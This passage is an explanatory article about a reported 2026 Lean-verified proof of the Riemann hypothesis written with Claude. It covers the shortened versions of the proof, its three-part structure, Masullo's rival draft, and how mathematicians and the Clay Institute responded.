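The communities accepted the proof without knowing how it worked. Alpöge himself had not mastered some of the mathematics that Claude used. If Claude had proved the theorem in a completely different way, the four criteria would have given the same result.

A few days later, on November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions of the proof, again written with Claude. According to *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), one has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, while the other has about 76,000, not counting comments and blank lines. Both prove the same results as the original. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the compact version the next day, and the software found no errors. Sutherland's checks also went well.

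Someone who had already used Alpöge's theorem to prove a result about primes could replace his library with the compact one, keep the theorem's name, and leave their own proof unchanged. By proof irrelevance, the 17-million-line and 76,000-line proofs of `RiemannHypothesis` are equal. The replacement would save a lot of computing time without changing what anyone could prove from the theorem.

The short version is also evidence against a hidden exploit. If a proof depends on a kernel bug, most of its mathematics is unnecessary, because a proof of `False` proves everything. Gopinathan reduced the Collatz "disproof" to a small proof of `False`. Sernau's team removed more than 99 percent of Alpöge's code and still needed 76,000 lines. They weren't looking for an exploit, so this doesn't rule one out, but it is what one would expect from a genuine proof with a lot of padding.

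The text that came with the proof was less reliable than the code. Alpöge had written that a version in ordinary prose was more than 250,000 pages long, and news outlets repeated the figure. On November 23 he apologized and said he had been joking. No checker had examined that claim, and the error did not affect the theorem.

### What the route is good for

Mathematicians want to know why the hypothesis is true, and for that they need the route. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the library, divides the argument into three parts:

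1. The hard part is an estimate. It shows that certain weighted sums over the primes up to x, after subtracting their expected values, stay below roughly √x. The bound holds throughout long ranges of x that occur arbitrarily far out.
2. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would eventually push these sums above the bound, so there is no such zero.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each nontrivial zero to the left of 1/2 with one to the right. There are none on the right, so there are none on the left either, and all of them have real part exactly 1/2.

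The guide's makers also had Lean check the second and third parts separately, with the estimate as an explicit hypothesis. A reader can therefore accept that the estimate implies the Riemann Hypothesis and concentrate on the estimate.

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarizes Rubinstein's 15-step explanation of the estimate. The proof connects the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, and builds objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. These requirements conflict for the same reason that a positive whole number divisible by 1,000 can't be less than 1,000. The conflict eventually produces the exponent 1/2.

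On November 29, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the proof to the zeta functions of certain number systems larger than the rational numbers. A different proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might not have extended this way, so the choice of proof mattered here. The extension assumes three results as axioms. An outside check found that the code compiles and uses exactly those three, but someone still has to confirm that each axiom matches the published theorem it is meant to state.

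### Masullo's draft

Another proof attempt, by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, became public within hours of Alpöge's. Masullo had been working on the problem for almost 12 years without AI. His former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, had been reading the manuscript for months, and they had planned to spend another year improving it. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, released the draft in his *Hurried Announcement* (2026) and asked others to check it, formalize it and fill any small gaps.

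The 940-page draft is unfinished. Masullo said it was not fit for submission, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* In the same report, Conrad called the proof credible and without major gaps. But about eight hours after his announcement, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it, and he declined to judge whether the strategy was correct. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that on page 522 Masullo left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the location of the zeros. The draft is therefore still a proposed strategy for a proof, and mathematicians are still reading it.

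If Masullo completes the proof and someone formalizes it in Lean, the result would be another proof of `RiemannHypothesis`, equal to Alpöge's, and replacing Alpöge's proof with it could not strengthen any later theorem. The work could still add other theorems to the formal library. Masullo is aiming at Hecke L-functions, a wider family that includes the Dirichlet ones, and a theorem about all of them would be a new proposition. His general lemmas would also be new theorems that other people could use for other purposes.

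Mathematicians would gain much more from Masullo's proof. Conrad says that its approach is completely different from Alpöge and Claude's, so it could reveal connections that theirs doesn't. It also has an author who can explain it. A mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) had no doubt about preferring to read the "merely-a-thousand page" draft over something "inscrutable" from proprietary technology. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand.

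### Waiting for an explanation

James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who won the Fields Medal, was "98 or 99 percent certain" of Alpöge's proof before the communities certified it. He mainly cautioned that one has to make sure a Lean proof establishes the intended statement. He later told reporters he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understood it.

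Several people are trying to change that. Rubinstein's written account had reached 265 pages by November 22, though it still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Two longer accounts have 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the work on both, and no human has yet completed an independent review of either. By the start of December, readers had raised some points about terminology and technical details, but nobody had documented a serious error in the proof.

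The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The prize rules, which also apply to Navier–Stokes, require a two-year wait and general acceptance, and a Lean certificate doesn't replace either. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" and expected it to take time to understand. He told the BBC that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the million-dollar prize, because its rules dated from "a pre-AI era".
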